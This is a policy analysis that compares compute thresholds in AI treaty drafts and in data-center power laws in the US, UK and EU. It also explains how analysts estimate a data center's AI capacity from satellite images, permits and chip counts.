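Different limits on training explain most of the gap between these drafts. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, while the other two ban runs only above 10^27 and start licensing or registration at 10^25.

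A capacity threshold backs up a training limit, so it makes sense to compare each threshold with the limit it supports. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a training run that Scher and colleagues prohibit. At half its peak speed, a cluster just below Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need 63 years to reach 10^27 operations, and one just below 10^17 FLOP/s would need more than 600. By this measure, the 16-chip threshold is the most lenient of the three. If Scher and colleagues had banned only training runs above 10^27 operations and kept their two-year margin, they could have set the threshold at 16,000 chips.

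The underlying disagreement is therefore about which models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the training limit below the level of today's leading models because, they say, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

The drafts also enforce their limits differently. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes that manufacturers build controls into the hardware. Each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of clusters without an inspector having to visit. Scher and colleagues don't trust the security of current chips enough for this, so their draft relies on monitored facilities and human inspectors.

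### Why the thresholds would have to fall

A threshold in FLOP/s or chips is based on the assumption that a dangerous model takes a certain amount of computing to train. Better algorithms and data reduce that amount. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. By that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. To keep the same capability out of reach of unmonitored clusters, a regulator would have to cut the threshold at the same rate.

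The pace is very uncertain. Estimates range from about 3-fold a year to about 60-fold. A tenfold gain takes 25 months at the low end and less than seven at the high end. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold reduction to a single invention, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A regulator might get little warning of another such jump.

| Limit today | Same protection after a tenfold gain | H100-equivalents (eight-bit) | Server power |
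|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.6 H100s | 1.6 | 2 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s | 5 | 6 kW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | 51 | 64 kW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 505 | 640 kW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 5,050 | 6.4 MW |

The last row assumes that running a model also becomes ten times more efficient, which doesn't follow from progress in training.

The 16-chip threshold would fall to a single H100 soonest, after about two and a half years at the slow pace and about eight months at the fast one. Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would take between one and a half and nearly six years. Below that level, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible, so they want to restrict research on better training methods. Without such restrictions, their threshold would be obsolete soon after the treaty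 took effect.

Whether a threshold must fall as algorithms improve depends on what the overseer is worried about. If a certain capability is dangerous no matter who else has it, the threshold must fall. But better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who may stay ahead of everyone else. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the concern is whichever models are most capable at a given time, it may be enough to watch those developers, and the threshold could stay where it is or rise.

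Both kinds of draft allow the limits to change. Under Aguirre's proposal, the international agency could lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if that seemed safe. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the chip threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. If a discovery by one country's companies had prompted the change, that country would have a reason to refuse.

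### Cost and intrusion

A 16-chip threshold can still cover universities and small firms, even if it spares hobbyists, as its supporters argue. A department with three eight-chip servers, whose chips would be worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, would have a covered cluster. The appendix mentions start-ups and research organizations as targets for investigation by day 100.

The department might tolerate using the servers remotely, since many researchers rent their computing anyway, but the training rules would be a bigger problem. At the assumed speed, 24 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about five days. For any longer run, the department would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. It would also have to give the technical body access to its code and training data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. That comes close to a ban for researchers whose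 work is trying new techniques. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

Scher and colleagues suggest reducing the burden on chip owners by buying their chips or subsidizing electricity for those who move them. Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives for universities and start-ups that place their chips in large data centers, or cheap shared facilities so they don't need to own chips. These measures would shift some of the cost to taxpayers but would not ease the approval process.

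A fixed threshold would also cover more people over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. At that rate, the capacity of 16 H100s would cost about $135,000 after five years, down from $500,000.

Lower thresholds also require more intrusive ways of finding chips. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful for 1,000 and not useful for 100. For domestic searches for clusters of 100 or 16, they turn to sting operations and monitoring black markets, so a government that lowered its threshold from 10,000 chips to 16 would need more police work as well as more inspectors.

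Heim and Koessler advised pairing strict duties with a high threshold, other things equal, but this draft combines the strictest duties with the lowest threshold. The paper proposing it acknowledges that governments could abuse the powers it gives them, but argues that a race to superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of a few people. That argument is only as strong as the paper's estimate of the danger, and someone who expects superintelligence to be distant or easy to control would see little reason to accept resident inspectors in a university's server room.

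A cheaper treaty could cover only the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so a treaty that covered 99 percent of them would leave about 200,000 unmonitored. If those were H100s, anyone who could pool them could complete a banned run in under an hour and a half. But pooling chips from thousands of small holders would be very hard, so the objection is stronger if the unmonitored chips are in a few hidden clusters of several thousand than if they are scattered in groups of 20.

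### Chips or data centers

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should track chips rather than data centers, because chips are closer to what the agreement is about. If inspectors visited every data center above 5 MW, for example, they would find no AI chips at most of them, and where they did find some, they would ask about the chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power use was unrelated to AI.

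AI sites have grown quickly since then, so the figure is probably lower now, but the argument doesn't depend on it much. AI's electricity use is concentrated in a few very large sites, so the share of data centers without AI chips is likely to be higher than the share of power that goes to other work. Even if AI used half of all data center power, most medium-sized sites might have no AI chips.

Some data centers are also too sensitive for foreign inspectors, such as those that run classified government networks. A power threshold would cover them regardless of their contents, while a chip threshold would exempt them if they had no AI chips. But that would have to be verified, because a government hiding a secret AI project would also claim that its site had none. Good records could settle the matter without a visit, since inspectors who knew where every AI chip was would know that none were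 in the classified building. Scher and Thiergart think such records are feasible for new chips because fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make them.

Records of existing chips are much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

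The case for tracking data centers instead of chips is that outsiders can see large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a hundred H100s, by contrast, fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable external cooling. A foreign government or research group has some chance of proving that a country left a very large site off its declaration, but would probably need sales records or an informant to prove that it left 5,000 chips off its register. This advantage shrinks with the size of the data center and disappears by 16 chips.

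Chips that could securely report their own location would be easier to check remotely. Scher and colleagues expect the necessary security features to take another two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or add them to old ones.

The treaty draft counts chips to decide what is covered, then requires those chips to be kept in declared data centers that inspectors can monitor. Any group of chips over the limit found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its use. Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but they accept that data centers alone may be enough for domestic rules, where the regulator deals with companies rather than a state determined to deceive it. To supplement a crude power threshold, a domestic regulator can also ask each covered operator how many AI chips it has.

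## Laws that select data centers by electrical power

Legislators have already written several power thresholds for data centers, ranging from 0.5 MW to 100 MW. Most are meant to save energy, protect digital services from attack, or keep households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need, rather than to make AI safer. An AI regulator could borrow one of these thresholds, but would need to know what it was designed to do.

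### Low thresholds in Europe

The European Union's threshold comes from an energy-saving law, Directive 2023/1791, which requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy performance. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 lists what they must report each year, including floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, storage capacity and network traffic. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

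At 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 500 kilowatts can run about 340 H100s. The threshold therefore covers almost any AI cluster that a regulator is likely to care about, along with many data centers belonging to banks, hospitals and phone companies. This breadth is tolerable because operators only have to fill in a form once a year. Outsiders learn little from the reports, because the Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the Union, and some operators failed to report in the first round in 2024. An AI regulator with access to the individual reports would have a useful list of sites and their sizes, but would still have to find out which ones held AI chips.

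The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, is meant to protect services that people depend on. As introduced, it applies to data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data center only for its own business. Operators must manage security risks and report serious incidents.

The higher threshold for private facilities makes sense for cybersecurity, since an attack on a shared data center can disrupt many customers. It would be perverse for AI oversight, because an AI developer could run almost 6,900 H100s in its own building without being covered, while a firm that rented out 700 would be covered.

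### The American law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. Most of the act speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, but according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, it is also meant to stop new AI data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

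The bill went through several versions. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) analyzes the September 30 draft, which had more than one definition of a data center. One part applied to a "covered load", meaning electricity demand of 20 MW or more from data centers or "high-density computing facilities", including for AI, cloud computing, data hosting and cryptocurrency mining. It barred utilities from charging other customers for costs incurred only because the covered load had connected, such as new power plants and local lines.

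Another part of the draft covered the price of long-distance transmission, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. It applied to any "computational load site", defined as one or more buildings at a single location that mainly contain computing infrastructure and connect to the bulk-power system. The definition had no size limit.

The Senate amended the draft before passing it. For example, the draft gave FERC 270 days to revise its transmission pricing policy, while Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* (2026) reports that the signed law allows 90. The 20 MW threshold very likely survived, because TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) still gives it for the bill that the Senate passed, and the House approved the Senate's version. Coin Insider also reports that the law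 sets no threshold for electricity consumption, but that statement concerns transmission pricing, which had no threshold in the draft either.

A pricing rule doesn't need a size limit because each site pays according to how much power it uses. If a 2 MW data center pays for its share of a power line, it pays about a tenth as much as a 20 MW one. Oversight rules can't easily go without a size limit, because filing a report or hosting an inspector costs a small operator nearly as much as a large one.

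The draft of BAAJA applied its 20 MW protections only to data centers that connected to the grid after enactment, and AP likewise describes the signed law's duties as falling on new data centers. This is fair to owners who planned their sites under the old rules, but the same limit in an AI oversight law would exempt every large site that exists today.

The act's reporting duty seems to fall mainly on utilities. According to a fact sheet that Edwards cites, they would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately from other sales. The draft defined a "data center entity" as an end-user, or a group of end-users in one place, whose main purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital data. Separate sales figures would show how much electricity data centers use in each utility's territory, but not which data centers run AI. If utilities reported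 only totals, the figures would not identify individual sites either.

### Bills at 50 and 100 megawatts

Other American proposals from the same period use higher thresholds. The House passed H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it. BTW Media describes the bill's threshold as a combined peak demand of at least 100 MW at a single site or campus that uses electricity mainly for computing and data storage. Like BAAJA, the bill is about who pays for the grid, but it is weaker because, as TechRadar's *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* points out, state regulators would only have to consider adopting the rules.

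The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026, comes closer to selecting AI facilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill covers any facility or connected group with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW that houses infrastructure for training, running or deploying AI. Operators would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish the reports without confidential business information. An operator whose report was six months late could face a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay.

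A 2024 version of the bill had no power threshold and would have created only a voluntary reporting system. Once reporting became compulsory, the drafters had to specify who had to report.

These environmental reports could be more useful to an AI regulator than BAAJA's sales figures, because each would name an operator and confirm that a site houses AI. But the bill has not passed, and it covers pollution and resource use. An operator could fully comply without disclosing how many chips it has or what it uses them to train.

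Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill, partly about AI safety, that would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress adopts a comprehensive AI law. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, that law would have to address federal oversight of AI systems, job losses, electricity bills and the environment. The sentence that imposes the ban contains no megawatt figure, so taken alone it would seem to apply to a university installing a few AI servers as well as to a developer planning a gigawatt campus.

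A ban needs a more careful definition than a pricing rule does, because a ban that covers a data center by mistake stops the owner from building it, while a pricing rule only increases the owner's bill. An exemption for small sites would limit the damage, but the drafters would then have to choose a threshold.

The table below compares the main rules. It treats the American thresholds as facility power and assumes a peak PUE of 1.2.

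| Rule | Purpose | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy rules | Energy saving | 500 kW of IT power | 340 | In force |
| UK bill, shared sites | Cyber-security | 1 MW of IT power | 690 | Introduced 2025 |
| UK bill, private sites | Cyber-security | 10 MW of IT power | 6,900 | Introduced 2025 |
| BAAJA covered load | Grid costs | 20 MW | 11,500 | Signed December 2026 |
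| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Environmental reporting | Over 50 MW | 28,700 | Proposed |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Grid costs | 100 MW | 57,300 | Passed by the House only |

The Ratepayer Protection Act's threshold is close to the old American cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which corresponds to about 88 MW of facility power for a cluster of H100s.

### Why legislators choose power

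Most of these laws are about electrical power itself. A utility has to build the same substation for a 100 MW data center whether its machines train AI models or store photographs, so power would be a natural criterion even if chips were easy to count.

Power also has practical advantages that would carry over to AI oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) notes that data centers have generally obtained their electricity from local utilities. Utilities already measure the power they supply, so a company other than the operator has a record of how much the site draws. The utility also has a financial interest in an accurate figure, since it has to build enough equipment to supply the site and recover the cost.

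Developers have to settle how much power they need before they build. The BAAJA draft required a utility to obtain financial assurances or contributions before building or upgrading anything for a covered load. It also counted projects built in phases if they could reasonably be expected to reach 20 MW when complete. A regulator using such a rule could learn about a site while it was still being planned. A chip threshold takes effect later, when the chips are ordered or delivered.

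Operators would find it harder to understate their power needs than their chip count. If an operator tells the utility that it needs 15 MW and then installs 40 MW of equipment, the grid connection may not be able to supply it. An operator that declares 5,000 chips and installs 15,000 doesn't face this obstacle if it has enough electricity. An operator could still evade a power threshold by making up the difference with its own generators or by spreading its machines over several sites. Many power thresholds therefore come with rules for adding sites together.

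Finally, a power threshold doesn't depend on the type of chip. This avoids the disputes over number formats and sparsity that arose over the American cluster rule, and the regulator doesn't need to update a list of chips whenever a manufacturer releases a new one. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, probably has four types of Google's own chips. The regulator would need to know how many of each it contains to calculate its capacity in operations per second, but not to determine whether it exceeds 100 MW.

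Power thresholds are also ambiguous. The European laws count IT power, while American bills generally refer to the demand of the whole site. A site that draws 20 MW can power about 11,500 H100s if its peak PUE is 1.2, but only about 9,800 if it is 1.4. With 20 MW of IT power, it could run about 13,800. Site demand is easier to meter, but a threshold based on it lets operators with more efficient cooling run more chips without exceeding the limit.

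A half-empty data center draws much less power than it could, so a rule based only on past peak demand would miss a new site until its owner had filled it. The Environmental Impacts Act addresses this by counting either peak load or rated capacity.

Metering also works less well for sites that generate their own power. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* describes data centers that build their own power plants or locate next to existing ones. BAAJA's rules may encourage this, since AP reports that new data centers will have to pay for the demand they add or build their own power sources. A site with no grid connection would fall outside the draft's definition of a computational load site, however many AI chips it held. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about grid costs, but it would be a serious loophole in a law about AI.

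Even energy policymakers don't agree on how much power makes a site large. The Energy Department suggested 20 MW when it asked FERC in October 2025 to speed up grid connections, according to White & Case. FERC's June 2026 order let grid operators define "large load" themselves, according to Inside Climate News. This may suit local grids, since the same load can strain one and hardly affect another. The danger an AI model poses doesn't depend on the local grid, so an AI regulator would have no similar reason to vary the threshold by region.

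### Adding a test of purpose

A site's electricity use doesn't show whether it runs AI, so legislators have added conditions about the site's purpose. These conditions vary widely.

Some rules have no such condition. Senator Adam Schiff's Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would apply to all facilities that use more than 50 MW (ConsumerAffairs, *Senate bill would make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 2026), which could include factories. The Ratepayer Protection Act originally covered any non-residential customer with a demand of 100 MW or more, but committee leaders narrowed it to data centers in July 2026.

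The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, opposed that change. It argued that the public would remain exposed to costs caused by growth in other industries, according to Broadband Breakfast. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that data center and technology companies have long wanted the same treatment as other large users, and that the change could lead to lawsuits. The companies' argument is reasonable for grid costs, because a steel mill that needs a new substation imposes the same cost as a data center that needs one. It doesn't carry over to AI oversight, because a rule for that purpose should exclude steel mills.

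Most of the American proposals instead cover only sites used mainly for computing. The bill H.R. 8033 covers groups of buildings with a total peak demand above 50 MW if most of the buildings "primarily contain" equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. An inspector can check this by walking through the buildings. The requirement excludes steel and paper mills but not cryptocurrency mines or ordinary data centers.

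A computing test can also leave out sites that matter. The BAAJA draft excluded computing equipment that is "merely ancillary" to a facility with another main commercial or industrial purpose. The exclusion was presumably meant to exempt places like a factory with a server room. But a carmaker with a 500 MW plant might argue that a 30 MW AI cluster on the same site, which could hold more than 17,000 H100s, is ancillary to making cars.

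Only a few rules require a connection with AI. The July 2025 permitting order covers projects that need over 100 MW of new load, and Mayer Brown's *Federal Action To Fuel Data Center Boom* (2025) lists the eligible uses as AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation and synthetic data generation. Projects covered by the order may get faster environmental reviews and, if they qualify, loans, grants or tax incentives. Developers therefore have a reason to say that their projects are for AI. An oversight law would give them a reason to deny it, so a definition that works for permits may not work for inspections.

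The drafter must also decide how much AI a data center needs to have before the law covers it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Environmental Impacts Act covers facilities that "house" AI infrastructure. Read literally, this would include a 60 MW data center with a single rack of AI chips, and most large data centers may soon have at least that. Requiring AI to be the main use would exclude such sites, but it would also exclude a 300 MW cloud campus that devoted 100 MW to AI, enough for nearly 60,000 H100s. Setting a minimum power for AI equipment, such as 20 MW, would avoid both problems. The operator would then have to declare how much of the site's load came from AI chips, because the utility's meter can't show this.

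Each added condition excludes more irrelevant sites but makes the rule harder to check from outside. Under an AI-only definition, a company that wrongly decided it wasn't covered would send nothing, and the regulator might never notice. A regulator might do better to leave purpose out of the legal definition and ask the operator of every large data center about its AI chips, because a false answer would be an offense.

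### How a fixed power threshold drifts

More efficient chips provide more computing power per megawatt, as at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Servers with H100s provide about 690 per megawatt.

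The next table shows how much computing would fit in facilities at three of the American thresholds, again assuming a peak PUE of 1.2. The last column gives the IT power needed for 10^20 eight-bit operations per second.

| Efficiency of the chips | H100-equivalents at 20 MW | At 50 MW | At 100 MW | IT power for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 11,500 | 28,700 | 57,300 | 73 MW |
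| Omaha in 2026 | 14,000 | 35,000 | 70,000 | 60 MW |
| Omaha as projected for 2028 | 38,000 | 95,000 | 191,000 | 22 MW |

At the 2028 ratio, a cluster just large enough for Executive Order 14110 to have required a report would need about 26 MW of facility power. Of these three power thresholds, only the 20 MW one would cover it. A facility just under 100 MW could have almost four times that cluster's capacity, and one just under 50 MW could have nearly twice as much.

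The projected improvement in efficiency at Omaha is about 1.6 times a year, in line with the general trend that Scher and Thiergart cite. The projection assumes which chips will go into the last two buildings. When Epoch AI last described the site, Google had cleared the land for those buildings but had not started construction. If they are finished late or Google fills them with older chips, the site will be less efficient than the table suggests.

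The figures may also understate how much a new site could hold, because they average old and new buildings together. Omaha's first two buildings have 88,000 H100-equivalents and 158 MW of IT power, or about 560 per megawatt, which is fewer than H100 servers provide. The third building added 111,000 with 79 MW, or about 1,400 per megawatt. A new 20 MW facility with equipment similar to the third building's would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 14,000.

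Epoch AI expects the fifth building to add 401,000 H100-equivalents, also with 79 MW. If none of that increase comes from replacing chips in the older buildings, the new one would have about 5,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 20 MW facility built to the same standard would have roughly 85,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 × 10^20 operations per second. By then an operator could build a cluster well above the old federal threshold without exceeding BAAJA's.

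A regulator could lower the power threshold as AI chips improve. To keep covering every facility with at least 14,000 H100-equivalents, a threshold of 20 MW today would have to fall to about 7 MW by the third quarter of 2028, based on Omaha's average. But ordinary data centers don't use less power when AI chips improve, so each reduction would cover more of them. A threshold in chips or operations per second could stay the same and would not cover any additional sites without AI chips.

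The legislators who wrote these laws have little reason to lower their thresholds in this way. A megawatt puts the same strain on the grid whatever the chips can do with it, so a fixed threshold remains correct for a law about electricity costs. An AI regulator that relied on BAAJA's definition would therefore depend on a number that Congress might leave unchanged for decades, or raise if utilities found 20 MW loads easier to handle.

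The drift matters less if the regulator only wants to watch the largest sites, because those are using more power as well as better chips. Omaha's IT power is due to rise by two-thirds by 2028, and the site already exceeds all of these thresholds several times over. A fixed threshold misses medium-sized sites, which would have been too weak to matter when the law was written.

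## Estimating a known site's capacity from outside

Part of the case for a power threshold is that outsiders can see much of the equipment that powers and cools a large data center. If an operator declares 15 MW, someone with a good photograph should be able to tell whether the actual capacity is closer to 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes in detail how its researchers estimate a facility's capacity without the operator's help. They must first know where the site is, and finding undeclared sites is a separate and harder problem.

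### What images and permits reveal

Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment is usually a set of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The substation connects the site to the grid. American substations usually look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables visible. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of two data center sites, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

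Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse, with pixels ten meters wide. They are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and they generally have to buy such images. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Checking one suspicious declaration is cheap at that price, but monthly images of several hundred sites would be expensive for a regulator.

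Permits fill some of the gaps. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and it may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity gives the facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. The owner may also depart from the plan in the permit, whereas an image shows what is on the ground. Local governments differ in what they publish, and some sites have no permits online.

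### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that cooling is a useful clue because his team wants to know a site's power first but often has little direct information about it.

The team collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Its statistical model uses these visible features to predict how much heat one unit can remove. The site's IT power follows from this:

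IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with the computers' heat. It is between 1 and the peak PUE. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha provides a check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removal:

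144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures for how much heat the towers can remove differ by less than 1 percent, but this doesn't establish how much power the computers can draw. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give the building 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's entry for the site lists only 79 MW per building and doesn't explain the difference.

The lower figure is plausible. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their nominal capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) describes a similar site in Iowa, where each building also has seven cooling towers and 79 MW of IT power. One building has 34 backup generators. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that building would need about 95 MW, or 2.8 MW from each generator, which is a common size for large diesel units. An inspector who relied on the towers alone could have overestimated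 the capacity of these buildings by a factor of more than two.

### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has at a site. The calculation can then start from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor, IT overhead, is the 14 percent allowance for other IT equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than counting fans, but the information it requires is harder to get.

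Usually the researchers know the power and have to infer the chips. They look at which chips the owner had bought by the time the building opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. If a Google site opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, they assume Nvidia's B200. Then they work out the number of chips and convert it to the common unit:

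Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. For servers from companies other than Nvidia, the researchers use 1.74 for the two overheads combined.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, lists 210 MW of IT power and 125,600 TPU v7 chips at a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner, or about 1.67 kilowatts per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 960 watts for the chip itself. Each chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the site has the equivalent of 293,000 H100s.

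The capacity estimate depends heavily on identifying the site's chips correctly. The entries for Google's Omaha and Council Bluffs sites and Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) give the same estimated IT power but very different computing capacities.

| Google site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | TPU types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | 101,000 | 430 | v4, v5e, v5p |
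| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 MW | 339,000 | 1,430 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |

Papillion's figure is low because it has older chips. Omaha and Council Bluffs have the same four types of chip, so the difference between them comes from the assumed proportions. Each site has a 79 MW building that the researchers estimate began operating on November 19, 2024. They estimate that the Omaha building holds 48,000 H100-equivalents and the Council Bluffs building holds 68,000. They updated the two entries a month apart, so changed assumptions could account for some of the gap.

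New information about chips can also change an estimate within days. On November 1, 2026, the log listed Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, at 97,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later Epoch AI cut this to 53,000, although its estimate of the site's IT power only fell from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had first assumed that all the chips were Huawei Ascend 910Cs, but it then assumed a mix of three Huawei chips and Nvidia's H20, which was designed for the Chinese market.

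The capacity estimate also depends on who is thought to own the chips, because different owners are likely to use different types. In October the researchers tentatively identified Meta as the owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids. In the same revision they cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because they now expected many of the chips to be an older type. They logged no change in the site's power.

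### How accurate the estimates are

The same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, and Epoch AI says that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model predicts. The observed errors have been smaller. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases they compared the model's predictions with a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

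That range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, since the researchers adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors. They more cautiously say that their estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If they estimate 100 MW, the site probably has between 71 and 140 MW, but one estimate in five will be further off.

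Several independent sources can narrow the range of estimates for a site's capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, researchers had six, including direct reports of its capacity and calculations based on its cooling and chips. The resulting estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. They chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

Outside estimates of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis can be compared with the company's own numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 air-cooled chillers there in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed in an investor filing that the first cluster had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers, which would make the IT power about 239 MW. By June 2026 the filing implied about 946 MW of IT power, while the cooling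 equipment suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. These are good results for outside estimates, but the comparison depends on what the company meant by "compute power".

The same kind of evidence can expose an inflated claim. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite imagery suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling.

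The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which also have large fans but remove much less heat. Somebody noticed this error because the estimate was absurd, but a similar mistake at a smaller site, turning 15 MW into 40 MW, might have looked reasonable.

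The model can't estimate the capacity of some buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data centers are built this way, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but for now Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI computing, uses it routinely. An operator trying to avoid attention could presumably copy the design if it accepted limits on how densely it could pack its chips.

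An image may also show the cooling correctly without revealing which buildings are for AI. The *Changelog* records that Epoch AI's estimate for the Prometheus site in Ohio had included five ordinary Meta data centers and a tent building. After an industry expert said these buildings did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed, Epoch lowered its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

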